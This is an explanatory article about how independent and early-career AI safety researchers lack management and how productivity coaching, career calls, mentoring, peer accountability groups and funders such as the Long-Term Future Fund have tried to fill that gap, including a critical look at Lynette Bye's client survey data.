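# Coaching and accountability support for independent and early-career AI safety researchers

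## The management that independent AI safety researchers lack, and what can replace it

AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many work for AI companies, universities or nonprofit research groups. Others are independent researchers, who have no employer or university and usually live on a personal grant. The grant replaces a salary, but not the manager or doctoral supervisor who, in an ordinary research job, would set deadlines, question priorities and notice when someone was stuck. Since 2017, coaches, small charities, volunteer groups and training programmes have tried to provide that support.

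Many of these researchers, coaches and funders belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), part of EA Funds, has paid for many independent researchers and some of their coaches. It started in 2017 and announced its closure in 2026. EA Funds reports that the LTFF made more than 820 grants in that time, worth just under $35 million, including some for work on pandemics and other large risks.

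### Who works alone, and on whose money

Marius Hobbhahn wrote *Some advice on independent research* (2022) after a year of doing such research alongside his doctorate. He argues that people who can design a good research agenda can often get a job at an existing institution, and that anyone without that skill will probably do poor research alone. He still sees quite a lot of people with reason to work independently, including students whose degree is in something else, researchers whose agenda no organisation has taken up, people who want part-time hours or a particular city, and people who would take a job if there were enough jobs. Some of them mainly want to learn, and he advises them to decide that before they start.

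It remains a problem that the least experienced researchers, who most need supervision, are least likely to get it when they work independently.

Funding comes in small, short-term grants. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) received 878 applications in the year to March 2023 and funded 263 of them, at an average of $34,600, according to *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023). Its fictional but representative examples include $55,000 for a theoretical computer scientist to work independently for a year somewhere cheap, and $7,500 for a physics doctoral student to spend four months moving into AI safety. As a rule of thumb, new grantees could often expect about 70% of what they would earn in industry, according to the fund's April 2023 grant recommendations.

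An applicant to the Long-Term Future Fund sends in a proposal. One fund manager investigates it and scores it from −5 to +5, other managers may add scores, and the fund makes a grant if the average is above the current threshold. The researcher then starts work at home. Nobody at the fund had time to supervise grantees or call them every week. Asya Bergal, who was stepping down as its chair, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that fund managers generally gave it three to ten hours a week, and that EA Funds had one full-time employee. The median wait for an answer to an application was 29 days.

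### What a supervisor supplies

A decent manager or doctoral supervisor does at least five jobs for a researcher:

- **Choice of project.** Steering the researcher towards a question that matters and is small enough to finish, and saying when to drop it.
- **Deadlines.** Expecting something by Thursday.
- **Feedback.** Reading the work and saying what is wrong with it.
- **Early notice of trouble.** Spotting a missing skill, a stalled experiment or a miserable researcher before the money runs out.
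- **Moral support.** Being on the researcher's side, and telling them to take a holiday.

Hobbhahn's description of a typical grant project shows what happens without management. A newcomer has a plausible idea, and a funder with general knowledge of the field approves it. After some early progress, the project runs into obstacles. The researcher shrinks it to avoid them, finds the smaller version still too ambitious, and picks out a sub-question. As the grant nears its end, the researcher publishes an unfinished write-up, gets some polite praise, feels dissatisfied and moves on. This can happen without anyone being lazy. A supervisor would have reduced the project's scope in the first month or ended it in the second, but Hobbhahn points out that an independent researcher has to make that decision alone.

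### Three accounts of working alone

Bart Bussmann's *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* (2023) describes two months of independent research on an LTFF grant. ("Alignment" is the part of AI safety that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend.) He loved the freedom, but no one told him what to work on, whether he had done enough for the day or whether he was heading in the right direction, and he describes the guilt that can come with taking a day off. He spent the first month at home and the second at a desk in the local EA office. He says the office made a lot of difference because colleagues made him take breaks, gave quick feedback and listened when he was stuck. He wanted to carry on, but another funder turned him down, so he signed up to deliver pizzas while he looked for the next grant.

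In *My first year in AI alignment*, which covers 2022, Alex Altair reports that he had no research partners or mentors, and nobody he talked to regularly about his work. Every morning he had to decide what to do, and he almost never had a clear reason to pick one thing over another. He spent most of the year trying to work out what "optimization" is, and when he explained his results, people said something like "huh, neat" and went away. He also has a lifelong attention problem. His best remedy was body-doubling, which meant paying graduate students minimum wage to sit next to him and do their own work. It worked so well that he counted each extra hour he could schedule with them as an extra hour of research.

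Altair's case shows that getting work done and judging whether it is worth doing are separate problems. A paid companion with no stake in alignment got him to his desk and kept him there, but at the end of the year he still didn't know whether the project was worth finishing.

The third account, *I'm leaving AI alignment* (March 2020), is by a software developer who writes as rmoehn and gave up after four years of trying to become a researcher from southern Japan. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had funded him for nine months; afterwards the LTFF and another EA fund rejected his applications. He admits to "dawdling", which he got under control too late. But when Linda Linsefors, who was interviewing early-career researchers about what would help them, asked in the comments about productivity coaching, he answered that he didn't think productivity was a big problem for him. He had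 needed a patient mentor in 2016, with time for a weekly video call. A month later he added that this mentor should have noticed that he lacked the basics of machine learning and ought to have spent a year or two studying instead of chasing projects and jobs.

This is hindsight, and he also said that more funding would have let him continue. The three essays are also not a survey. They come from people who like writing essays, and those who drift back to a software job after two bad months mostly don't write about it. Not everyone suffers, either. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), John Wentworth reported earning about $90,000 a year, setting his own agenda and enjoying himself enormously. The same year, four of the LTFF's six fund managers gave one of his applications the maximum score. Some people can do without a boss, but it is difficult for a funder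 to tell in advance which ones.

### Gleave's bar and the Shimi grant

Adam Gleave, then one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, wrote in its *May 2021* grant report that he applied "a fairly high bar" to long-term independent research because he thought it hard to be productive in isolation.

The occasion was an application from Adam Shimi, who had finished a doctorate in the theory of distributed computing in 2020 and wanted a year to move into alignment. The fund gave him $60,000. Shimi planned to keep summarising other people's research and to formalise "goal-directedness", roughly what it means for a system to pursue a goal. Gleave liked Shimi's literature review on the subject but was less sure about his track record, because his distributed computing work had only six citations and he had not worked in AI safety for long.

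Gleave gave three reasons for making an exception. Shimi's doctorate made him more likely to make progress with little oversight. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was informally mentoring him for about an hour a week, which Gleave thought would provide "accountability and an independent perspective". And Shimi wanted a job at an organisation but was struggling to find one during the pandemic, so the arrangement looked temporary.

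Only the second of these supplies any management. The doctorate reduces the need for it, and the job search limits how long Shimi would go without it. An hour a week is also not much, perhaps fifty hours over the year, and it cost the fund nothing. But the fund couldn't have provided the same support to many grantees. Giving a hundred of them an hour each would take a hundred hours a week, and the fund's managers each had only three to ten hours for all their fund work.

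In December 2021 the fund gave Shimi another $17,355 because he was short of money. *December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, reports continued excitement about his research. Hubinger, the manager who evaluated the top-up, had been Shimi's mentor at the time of the original grant and had stayed out of that vote. His enthusiasm is some evidence that the year went well, but it isn't an independent assessment, and it can't show what the weekly hour contributed.

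Other grants followed the same logic, with grantmakers reassured that an experienced researcher would be close to the work. Hubinger was only moderately excited by one anonymous applicant's $33,000 project in the May 2021 round, but thought much better of it because the applicant would work closely with people at an established safety organisation. Later that year, Oliver Habryka backed a $45,000, nine-month apprenticeship for Aysajan Eziz, whom he knew little about, because Eziz would be working with Wentworth.

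Daniel Eth, a guest manager in the May 2021 round, explained why that might matter when he recommended a third grant for Tegan McCaslin, who worked independently on AI forecasting and strategy. He thought the biggest danger of long-term independent work was that it would lose touch with the field's real concerns and end up nearly worthless. He also worried about weak feedback, and about good work going unread because no organisation circulates it. None of these three concerns was about working hours. He thought McCaslin had avoided the first, and suggested sharing more unfinished work to address the other two.

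### Which kind of help replaces what

"Support" can refer to several different services. *Productivity coaching*, such as Lynette Bye's, consists of regular one-to-one calls about priorities, goals and working habits, but not the content of the research. *Career coaching* is one-to-one advice on whether and how to enter a field, often in a single call. AI Safety Support, a small charity, offered such calls. Career coaching ends around the point when the lack of management becomes a problem. A *peer group* is a set of people in a similar position who provide *accountability* by telling each other, at set times, whether they did what they said they would do. A *mentor* is an experienced researcher who advises on the research itself. *Research management* means regular meetings with a staff member who helps plan and track a project alongside the scientific mentor, as in the MATS training programme.

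The table is a rough guide to what each can take over, assuming competent people and a coach with no research background.

| | Productivity coach | Peer group | Mentor | Research manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of project | Can ask how the plan serves the goal, but can't judge the question | Only if members know the area | Yes | Helps with scope and planning; leaves the science to the mentor |
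| Deadlines | Yes | Yes, while people keep turning up | Some, if calls are regular | Yes |
| Feedback on the research | No | Some, if members know the area | Yes | Some, depending on background |
| Early notice of trouble | Missed goals, bad habits, low mood | Missed goals, low mood | Wrong turns and missing skills | Slipping plans, low mood, friction with the mentor |
| Moral support | Yes | Yes | Depends on the mentor | Yes |

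When a client says that a promised section is finished, the coach can confirm that it was due on Friday but can't tell whether it is any good. More hours of work are a real gain if the project is sound, but not if the coach is helping someone do more of a project that a supervisor would have stopped. A coach who happened to know machine learning might have caught rmoehn's problem, but would then have been doing a mentor's job.

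Independent researchers can partly work around this by asking others for feedback. Hobbhahn recommends writing a two- or three-page plan early and asking a more senior researcher whether the project is worthwhile. Eth wanted McCaslin to show people unfinished work. Both tasks are unpleasant and easy to put off, but even a coach or peer group that couldn't give the feedback can make sure the researcher asks for it.

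Funders value extra hours of work in their own right. Elsewhere in the May 2021 report, while discussing top-up grants for doctoral students, Gleave said he would be very excited to buy an additional hour of a median junior AI safety researcher's time for $50, would weakly favour it at $100 and would lean against it at $200. The figures could be four times higher or lower for a particular person. At $50 to $100 an hour, a coach who reliably added one productive hour a week for fifty weeks would be worth roughly $2,500 to $5,000 a year. This estimate assumes that the coaching really adds those hours and that they go into worthwhile research.

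There aren't enough mentors for everyone. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that AI safety organisations were short of senior researchers who could mentor and supervise junior ones. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (May 2026) estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish technical research fellowships in 2026, and lists research managers among the hardest research staff to find. It also says that a good research manager needn't be a great researcher, which makes the shortage of managers look easier to fix.

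### What funders said in 2026

The LTFF's closure removes the funder that did most to describe the problem. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), the fund's departing head lists grants to individuals among the kinds that were legally complex for its parent charity, and says many such unusual grants took a disproportionate amount of time. The departing head also wants to preserve a well-known place where individuals with promising early projects can apply at any time, without an introduction.

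The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, accepts individuals, but they are not its main focus. In the launch announcement, EA Funds staff argue that the field already has plenty of ways to find and develop people but is short of organisations. Individuals can also apply to Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which pays for people to move into AI safety careers. In May 2026 it began assessing those applications jointly with the training organisation BlueDot Impact. The Transformative AI Fund offers grantees a funder who can make introductions and tell them what usually goes wrong, but its announcement doesn't mention regular supervision or coaching.

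## Lynette Bye's productivity coaching, its survey results and how funders judged it

Lynette Bye started coaching in October 2017 under the name EA Coaching. She had studied psychology at Harvard and researched self-control at the University of Pennsylvania, and 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, suggested she try coaching people in effective altruism. Bye (2019) reported more than 800 sessions with over 100 clients in the first year and a half. By October 2020 she had passed 1,500 sessions and 200 clients. She regularly asked clients how much the coaching had helped and published the results, including some unflattering ones.

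### What clients paid for

New clients signed up for four 50-minute calls and typically had between four and twelve in total. The standard price was $125 a call, but 80% of clients paid less, on a sliding scale that grants helped to fund.

Some of Bye's coaching helped clients get more focused hours out of a week by dealing with procrastination, email and unruly to-do lists. She was more excited about helping them set priorities. She helped clients decide which papers to write or jobs to apply for, which project steps to skip and when to ask for help, and then held them to weekly goals. She thought a couple of hours on someone's top priority might be worth a full day of less important work. When clients wanted to maximise their hours, she often steered them back to priorities, partly because she worried about burnout.

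Matthijs, a client who let Bye use his name, was a research affiliate at the Center for the Governance of AI and was also doing a doctorate in Copenhagen on law and global catastrophic risks. He had trouble protecting time for his main research, and helping him with this didn't require Bye to know any law. She advised him on daily goals, a better working environment and commitment devices, which are arrangements that penalize backing out of a plan, such as promising a friend money if a draft is late. He also credited her with making him set concrete weekly goals and objecting when they were vague. He estimated that he gained 20 hours of deep work a month.

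Helping clients choose priorities is riskier for a coach who doesn't know the field. Bye thought she could do the most harm by changing people's priorities, if their explicit reasoning turned out worse than their intuition or they missed something crucial. She thought this unlikely because she prompted clients to consider how a plan could go wrong. But clients can only answer from what they already know, and rmoehn, for example, didn't know what he was missing.

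Many of Bye's clients also had more support than he did. In 2019, half of her clients worked at just seven organisations, including Open Philanthropy, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. About half worked on existential risks, mostly AI safety and policy. The rest worked on causes such as animal welfare or were changing careers. Her results therefore don't show how much coaching helps a researcher working alone on a grant. Such a researcher might gain more than her average client because nobody else sets them deadlines, or less if deadlines were never their main problem.

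### The survey results

Bye asked clients three main questions, and the MATS programme later used similar measures. She first asked how many extra productive hours, or hours' worth of output, they had gained over the past month because of the coaching. She then asked how large a grant they would have valued as much as their last four calls. Finally, she asked how likely they were to recommend her, on a scale up to 10. Answers to this last question give a Net Promoter Score (NPS), which is the percentage answering 9 or 10 minus the percentage answering 6 or below, and ranges from −100 to 100.

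| | 2019 evaluation | Mid-2019 to October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Productive hours gained per month, mean | 16.4 (48 answers) | 25 (57 answers) |
| Productive hours gained per month, median | 12.5 | 20 |
| Grant-equivalent value of four calls, mean | $1,522 (45 answers) | $6,857 (59 answers) |
| Grant-equivalent value of four calls, median | $800 | about $1,000 |
| Net Promoter Score | 39 | 36 (61 answers) |

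The mean grant-equivalent value more than quadrupled, while the median rose by a quarter. Very large answers caused the jump in the mean. The later answers ranged from $80 to $100,000, and the largest was more than the total of all 45 earlier answers, about $68,000. The 59 later answers total roughly $405,000, and the lower half account for at most $30,000 of that. The median is therefore the better guide to what an ordinary client thought.

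Bye also asked 22 clients what the four calls would have been worth if they were paying out of pocket. Their answers ranged from $100 to $3,000 and averaged $774. The average was above the full price of $500 but far below $6,857. Clients may have been more generous with a hypothetical funder's money than with their own, or some may have been thinking about what their work was worth to the world.

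In the later round, Bye tried to check the hours clients credited to coaching by asking for their total productive time in the past month, both before and after coaching. Among the 24 who answered both times, the average rose by 28 hours, close to the 25 hours that clients credited to coaching. Individual changes ranged from a loss of 40 hours to a gain of 130. When she asked clients directly how much they had gained, the lowest answer was zero, but she worded the question as if they had been more productive, which left no obvious way to report getting less done.

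The evidence on whether the gains last is weaker. In the 2019 evaluation, 20 answers from people who had stopped coaching, some of them a year or more earlier, averaged 15 extra hours a month. The answers varied a lot, and Bye found that after a year people no longer remembered whether they had learned something from her or elsewhere. Only three of the 11 clients she contacted after more than a year replied, although two others filled in the survey when they came back for more coaching. In a separate survey in January 2021, 14 former clients reported an average of 11 extra hours.

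That January survey went to her mailing list and some former clients, and the NPS for coaching was only 9, or about three more promoters than detractors among 32 answers. Bye called the scores low. Clients got the usual feedback form as they finished coaching, when goodwill was probably at its highest, so the lower score may be closer to what they thought once they had gone back to work. The survey's respondents cited better prioritisation as a benefit more than twice as often as working more, which fits Bye's own view of how her coaching helped.

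### How many of the hours were real?

Nearly all these figures are guesses by clients who liked their coach enough to answer a survey. Most people don't track their time, and a client who has spent several hours and perhaps $500 on self-improvement would like to think it worked. Bye made the same point and added that clients might feel social pressure to tell her she had helped. She expected the real gain to be smaller than reported. In 2019 she hoped more clients would start tracking their time, but by late 2020 only two had tracked it both before and after coaching.

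Regression to the mean may also explain the gain. People are more likely to look for a productivity coach in a bad month, and a bad month tends to be followed by a better one, with or without coaching. Bye offered her services in *What are the forum norms around advertising?* to people who were struggling to make progress or felt guilty about procrastinating, so she was likely to attract clients at a low point. The before-and-after comparison could show the same 28-hour gain if they had simply got over a slump.

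Bye replied that some clients came to her after trying to fix a problem for a long time without success. That is a reasonable answer for those clients, because their problems were unlikely to go away by themselves in the month they hired her. But she didn't say how many such clients she had.

A control group would help with both problems. When a reader suggested following up with people she had no room to coach, Bye replied that she took on everyone she thought she could help, which left no comparable group without coaching. She also said that paying clients would tolerate only so much data collection. Still, she could have randomly assigned new clients to start immediately or a month later, and compared the two groups before the second one started.

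The apparent improvement between the two rounds is particularly doubtful. Of the clients who started in 2018, 81% filled in the survey, compared with 43% of those who started in 2020. Bye had stopped following up with clients who hadn't replied, partly because she had heard that it seemed strange for paying clients to spend so much time giving her feedback. She had also moved the survey from after the first four calls to the end of coaching. If everyone who didn't reply had gained nothing, the average would be about 13 hours in the earlier round and 11 in the later one, so there would be no improvement. That assumption is too harsh, and the response rates don't match the survey periods exactly, but the comparison depends heavily on the clients who didn't reply.

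For these reasons Bye gave more weight to what clients did than to what they wrote on forms. In the 2019 figures, 93% finished their first four calls, 52% continued afterwards and 16% stayed for more than twelve sessions. Those paying the full $125 continued as often as those paying less. Continuation is better evidence than a recommendation score because it cost people something, but most clients had a discount, and several employers had arranged coaching for their staff. Bye also thought it was often fine for clients to stop after four calls, once they had the tools they needed, so it is hard to say what continuation rate would have been bad. She also pointed out that people may have kept coming because they enjoyed the calls, whether or not they got more done.

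Randomised trials give some independent reason to think that coaching can work. *The effects of executive coaching on behaviors, attitudes, and personal characteristics* (2023), a meta-analysis restricted to such trials, found that coaching was effective, especially at changing behaviour, including how people pursue goals and whether they reach them. *Workplace coaching* (Cannon-Bowers, Bowers and colleagues, 2023), another meta-analysis, also found positive effects, but warned that coaching had received little empirical research given its popularity. Earlier meta-analyses, summarised in *Effects and Side Effects in a Short Work Coaching* (2024), found no significant difference in results by the number or frequency of sessions, which is mildly encouraging for a four-call package. They also found slightly weaker effects for coaches from outside the organisation, as Bye was for nearly all her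 clients. People who receive executive coaching are typically leaders in organisations, with colleagues and settled jobs, and reaching a goal at work isn't the same as producing good research. The trials therefore make it more believable that Bye's clients gained something, but they can't confirm a gain of 16 hours a month, let alone 25.

### What an extra hour would have to cost

Bye's best guess was that her coaching produced a benefit of at least $720,000, against a cost of $370,000 in time and funding. The funding came to about $70,000 in 2018, which leaves roughly $300,000 for her own time, valued as if she were a junior employee at an EA organisation. She valued both her own time and her clients' hours using figures from an 80,000 Hours survey. 80,000 Hours suggested that these figures were probably too high, but Bye argued that the error should cancel out because it affected both the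 benefit and the cost.

An error in the value of people's time would only partly cancel out, because $70,000 of the cost was money. If the survey overstated that value by a factor of six, the benefit and the cost would both fall to $120,000, leaving no surplus. Overstating the hours gained matters more because it affects only the benefit, and halving the benefit would eliminate the surplus. Bye considered the estimate conservative because it left out the benefit of better priorities, but she called it very rough and advised donors to make their own.

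A simpler test is to compare the cost of coaching with what Gleave would pay for an extra hour of a median junior researcher's time. He would be very glad to pay $50, is weakly in favour of paying $100 and leans against paying $200. Four full-price calls in a month cost $500 and take 3.3 hours. If a researcher gains the 16.4 hours that clients reported in 2019, the net gain is 13.1 hours, at about $38 per hour.

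That is below even Gleave's lowest price, but only if every reported hour is real. At $100 an hour, $500 of coaching has to save five hours beyond the 3.3 spent on calls, so about half the reported hours must be real. At $50 the share rises to about 80%, and at $200 it falls to a little over a third. If clients reported double their true gain, coaching would cost about $100 per hour gained, a price at which Gleave was still weakly in favour.

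The example is slightly biased against coaching, because many clients had fewer than four calls in the month they described and because it leaves out any gain that lasted after the calls stopped. However, Bye's clients weren't all junior AI safety researchers.

Gleave's estimate was also for student stipends, not coaching. In the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report, he guessed that an additional $20,000 a year would give students two to eight more productive hours a week, as they spent it on things like cleaners and better equipment. That guess was based on no more measurement than Bye's surveys were. But part of his reasoning also applies to coaching. He preferred ten researchers producing 1.1 units of work each to eleven producing one each, because every additional person in a field makes communication harder. On that view, a funder should be willing to pay somewhat more to help an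 existing researcher get more done than to add a new one.

### What the funders thought

The EA Grants programme funded Bye's first year and a half of coaching. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) grant report lists $23,000 for her to coach more people working in AI safety and at EA organisations. She planned more than 600 sessions over the following year. Staff at EA organisations would pay perhaps $10 to $50 a call, and some people referred by 80,000 Hours would pay nothing.

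Oliver Habryka wrote the assessment because he had more time to do it. He said other managers had been more excited than he was about this grant and two others, and that the fund might not have made the three grants if he had been deciding alone. His account is therefore probably less enthusiastic than one by a manager who had pushed for the grant.

Habryka thought it was hard to make a career of productivity coaching, especially for someone young with little work experience, so he set a high bar. He wrote that Bye cleared it, "but only barely". He was persuaded by how organised she was, and believed that if her coaching hadn't been working, she would have noticed and moved on to something else.

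He was much less impressed by her testimonials. Bye had put around 60 of them on her website, and none mentioned anything negative. He thought any unbiased way of collecting opinions would have produced at least one complaint, so he concluded that he shouldn't update much on them. He suspected that she had been trying to give funders lots of positive information, and preferred the approach of another applicant, who had asked people to write to the fund anonymously. He also suspected that the wording of Bye's questions made both negative and highly positive answers less likely. The later surveys support his suspicion about negative answers, since nobody reported losing hours when Bye asked directly about gains, even though at least one client's total had dropped by 40. But many answers were highly positive, including one from a client who valued four calls at $100,000.

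Still, the Long-Term Future Fund report describes her work fairly favorably. Habryka saw a steady stream of small improvements, with few very large gains, and thought Bye's coaching was valuable because it was dependable. Coaches vary a lot, and trying out several is slow and expensive, so a client would pay for one who reliably helps a little. Bye described larger gains, writing that it was "not uncommon" for clients to report that coaching had doubled their output. The median client's gain of 12.5 hours a month is closer to Habryka's description.

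In a forum discussion of the grants, *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, he recalled encouraging her to charge clients something like $50 a session, even if she couldn't break even, so that she would only get people who found it worth that much. The subsidy he was writing about lowered the price to that level or below for many clients, which made coaching affordable for people on low pay but weakened price as a test of whether clients valued it.

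The EA Meta Fund, a sister fund for projects that support other EA work, was more straightforwardly positive. Its *July 2019* (2019) report describes another $23,000 grant to Bye. The fund's managers found her evaluation "fairly compelling" for such a young project, and argued that clients would probably need to have achieved only a small fraction of the gains they reported for the coaching to break even. But they were wary of relying too heavily on numbers, and expected to get more value from learning whether the idea worked than from the coaching itself.

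They gave her another $24,000 the next spring. The EA Meta Fund's *March 2020* (2020) report explains that the managers by then regarded subjective estimates of productivity as highly speculative. They relied instead on a reasonable theory of how coaching helps and on signs that Bye was running the project especially well. In 2019 she had held 600 sessions, as planned, and taken on more than 70 new clients. She was also collecting confidential reviews, which should have met part of Habryka's objection. But the number of sessions doesn't measure how much more her clients got done, and the experiment the fund hoped to learn from still had no control group.

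The three grants add up to $70,000, the total listed on the EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Coaching* page. That is about as much as two average Long-Term Future Fund grants in the year to March 2023, so the funders were risking relatively little.

At the start of 2024, Bye changed careers and took up a Tarbell Fellowship, which trains early-career journalists, to cover AI full-time. In *AI Journalist*, she says the subject had become too important for her not to write about, and promises to keep her coaching conversations with former clients and anyone else she has coached confidential.

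## AI Safety Support and volunteer accountability groups

Half of Bye's clients worked at seven organisations, while AI Safety Support (AISS) was for students, career changers and independent researchers, most of whom couldn't pay for help. JJ Hepburn and Linda Linsefors put up its first web page in May 2020. (It was Linsefors who asked rmoehn about productivity coaching when he gave up on alignment.) By October they had incorporated AISS as an association in Australia, and both were spending most of their working time on it.

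CivicGraph's *AI Safety Support Ltd*, a profile based partly on Australian charity records, describes the founders' principle as "helping instead of vetting". They helped anyone who wanted to work on AI safety, regardless of disagreements, without first asking them to prove their worth, whereas a grant fund has to vet applicants before helping them.

### What AISS offered

Anyone could book a free career call with AI Safety Support. In their launch post of November 2020, the founders said they didn't have all the answers, but thought they could probably give a newcomer a better map of the careers available. The charity's staff later said they could help undergraduates looking for research positions, software engineers and scientists looking for jobs in the field, and independent researchers or community organisers who wanted to apply for funding. A call might cover whether to go to graduate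 school or which of two positions to take. Staff would also discuss career advice the caller had read and how to act on it, and they could introduce the caller to other people.

One reader of an online guide to studying alignment said that it helped with what to learn but not with how to pay the bills. Someone pointed them to AISS, and they booked a call. This was a good use of a career call, which could give someone a sensible plan and a list of funders, though keeping to the plan was then up to them.

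Several of the other services were meant to give people company after the call:

- **Discussion days.** From June 2020 AISS held online events with a talk, an icebreaker and small-group discussions. By November there were two a month, at different hours so that people in Asia and the Americas could each make one of them. Participants could present unfinished ideas and get feedback.
- **Mentor matching.** People signed up as mentors, mentees or both, and the founders paired them. A third-year doctoral student, or an independent researcher with a few publications, counted as senior enough to mentor. The first pairs were due to start in January 2021, and a second round depended on how many people wanted one.
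- **A shared Slack workspace.** Andrei Alexandru had created the AI Alignment Slack, and AISS helped it grow. It had channels for finding study buddies, applying to graduate school and discussing particular subfields.
- **Health coaching.** In December 2021 Shay, a coach who already worked with AI safety researchers for free, announced that a donation through AISS would let her take many more. She covered sleep, stress, focus, exercise and ergonomics, in ongoing sessions after a 15-minute introductory call.
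- **Fiscal sponsorship.** AISS received and administered grants for projects with no legal entity of their own.

The mentoring scheme came closest to what rmoehn said he had needed. A mentor could be someone only halfway through a doctorate, which shows how short of supervisors the field was.

### What users said

The outcomes on record are testimonials. AISS doesn't seem to have published a count of its calls, a survey of the people who took them, or an annual review, so there is nothing to compare with Bye's figures, which are themselves weak. Linsefors published a discussion of survey responses in May 2021, but that survey was about what was holding people's careers back.

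AI Safety Support's events page quotes participants in events held from 2019 to April 2021, including some workshops the founders counted as forerunners of the charity. Nearly all of them were pleased. They met possible collaborators, heard about research related to their own, or felt for the first time that they belonged to a community. One participant in an online conference in May 2020 felt more motivated to engage with AI safety, "at least temporarily, no idea how long-term this will be". A follow-up six months later could have shown whether the motivation lasted.

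Shay published three testimonials. One client had suffered from fatigue and joint problems for about two years, and doctors had barely helped. The client now felt they understood what was wrong, though they were still working towards full health, and was relieved to no longer be worrying about it alone. Another was being treated for a bad knee. Shay said she wasn't a doctor and didn't diagnose or prescribe. None of the three clients mentions research, though someone in less pain probably does get more of it done.

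AISS received more praise in the comments on its farewell post, though people who comment on such posts are mostly those sorry to see the organization close. One user had relied on its sponsorship, health coaching, newsletter and Slack, and had found them all very helpful. One commenter thought AISS was especially valuable to newcomers without close connections to the field's inner circle.

### Accountability in a group and in a pair

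The study-buddy channel was a minor part of a large Slack. In 2022, someone who had just spent the summer at an alignment bootcamp in Berkeley, and had found it motivating to be around keen people, tried to build a whole workspace around the idea, called the AI Safety Accountability Programme (ASAP). It was mainly for people who hoped to work on AI safety but hadn't started.

Members would post short written updates, perhaps every two weeks, on what they had read, built, written or applied for. They could also join optional activities such as a weekly video call. If more than about six people joined, the founder planned to split them into smaller groups for personal check-ins, because people tend to feel less accountable in a large group. Everyone would still post progress reports in the main channel.

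At least 20 people joined ASAP, and members voted 14 to 6 to stay on Slack rather than move to Discord. The founder later added a note to the announcement saying that the experiment had been mostly unsuccessful and the group was no longer very active. The founder attributed this to the lack of a shared focus, such as the course or software library that other Slack groups had grown up around, and to having designed the group from the top down instead of letting members shape it.

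The founder had originally seen the first reason, the variety of members' work, as a strength. Other groups were tied to one reading list, and ASAP would suit people working on different things. But two people stuck on the same exercise have a reason to read each other's updates, while a stranger's list of finished books is easy to skip. Once nobody is reading the updates, members have little reason to write them. The announcement also invited people who couldn't make regular time commitments, which probably didn't help, because it left very little to hold them to.

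Accountability buddies are the same idea with two people. One pair met at an EA conference in London, where one of them had written in the conference app that he was looking for a partner. After a couple of trial meetings, they decided to continue. They met every week, usually on Sunday night, to review the past week and set goals for the next. Their full template took about an hour, though they often ran over because they liked to chat. After six months, they recommended the practice to others and set up a public table where people could find a partner.

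A pair has an obvious advantage over a group because anyone who misses a meeting leaves one particular person alone on a video call. A pair can also change its format freely, as this one did repeatedly, which avoids the top-down problem. But it ends as soon as either person loses interest. The two partners described their advice as encouragement to experiment, and it draws on a partnership that worked.

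A commenter on the ASAP announcement had a more basic worry, that accountability usually means doing what you promised, even if an outside observer could have spotted early that it was a mistake. The commenter thought the real bottleneck was getting people to share drafts and hear what was wrong with them. Buddies can give a little of this feedback. The London pair's examples include asking whether a textbook is the best way to learn linear algebra when there is a good video series. But it is much harder for a friend to judge whether a research agenda makes sense.

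### Does reporting progress help?

Psychologists have often tested whether monitoring progress helps people reach their goals. In *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (2016), Benjamin Harkin and colleagues combined 138 studies, which had nearly 20,000 participants in total. Getting people to monitor their progress more often improved their success at reaching goals by 0.40 standard deviations on average, usually considered a small to medium effect. The benefit was larger when people physically recorded their progress, and when they reported it to someone or made it public.

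This supports using a fortnightly Slack post, which does both, but with two caveats. First, the results for public and private monitoring come from different experiments, so other differences between the experiments could explain part of the gap. Second, many of the experiments concerned health goals such as losing weight, where progress can be measured on a scale, whereas a researcher can truthfully report ten hours of reading every week without getting any closer to a result.

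The meta-analysis is also about what happens when people monitor their progress, but ASAP failed at an earlier step because its members stopped reporting. Bye and Altair's companions were paid to turn up, while volunteers have only goodwill to motivate them. It seems likely that a peer group works about as well as the research suggests while it lasts, and that most of the difficulty is in keeping it going.

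### Who paid for AISS

AI Safety Support had almost no funders at first. In the launch post, the founders asked for donations through sites such as Patreon and explained that a fairly large gift they had been expecting was delayed indefinitely.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists a later, larger grant of $200,000 for general support of AISS from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through another charity. Six recommenders rated the applications under a procedure that favours projects at least one recommender is excited about over projects everyone mildly likes, so the grant doesn't show that the group as a whole thought highly of AISS. According to the announcement, some of the listed grants might not go through.

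The Long-Term Future Fund gave Hepburn a personal grant of $25,000 for six months' salary, so that he could continue his one-to-one support and work out what to do next (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021, *July 2021*). Evan Hubinger, who wrote up the grant, said the organisation had "an unclear future". He thought Hepburn was doing good work and would have been disappointed to see him take a day job, which Hepburn expected to need without the grant. But Hubinger had no strong view on whether one-to-one support was the right job for him, and thought he would also be a great fit for other operations roles. So the grant mostly reflects confidence in Hepburn, and is little evidence of how valuable the calls were.

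In February 2022 the fund gave Hepburn another $80,000 for health coaching for people working on AI safety (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *April 2023*). That grant was bigger than Bye's three combined. It appears in a table with only a one-line description, so the fund's reasons aren't public. The same table lists other small experiments in helping individuals: $50,000 for Hobbhahn to pilot a way of nudging promising people into the field faster, $10,000 for Carson Jones to help alignment researchers improve through one-to-one conversations, and $5,200 for an "AI Safety Nudge Competition".

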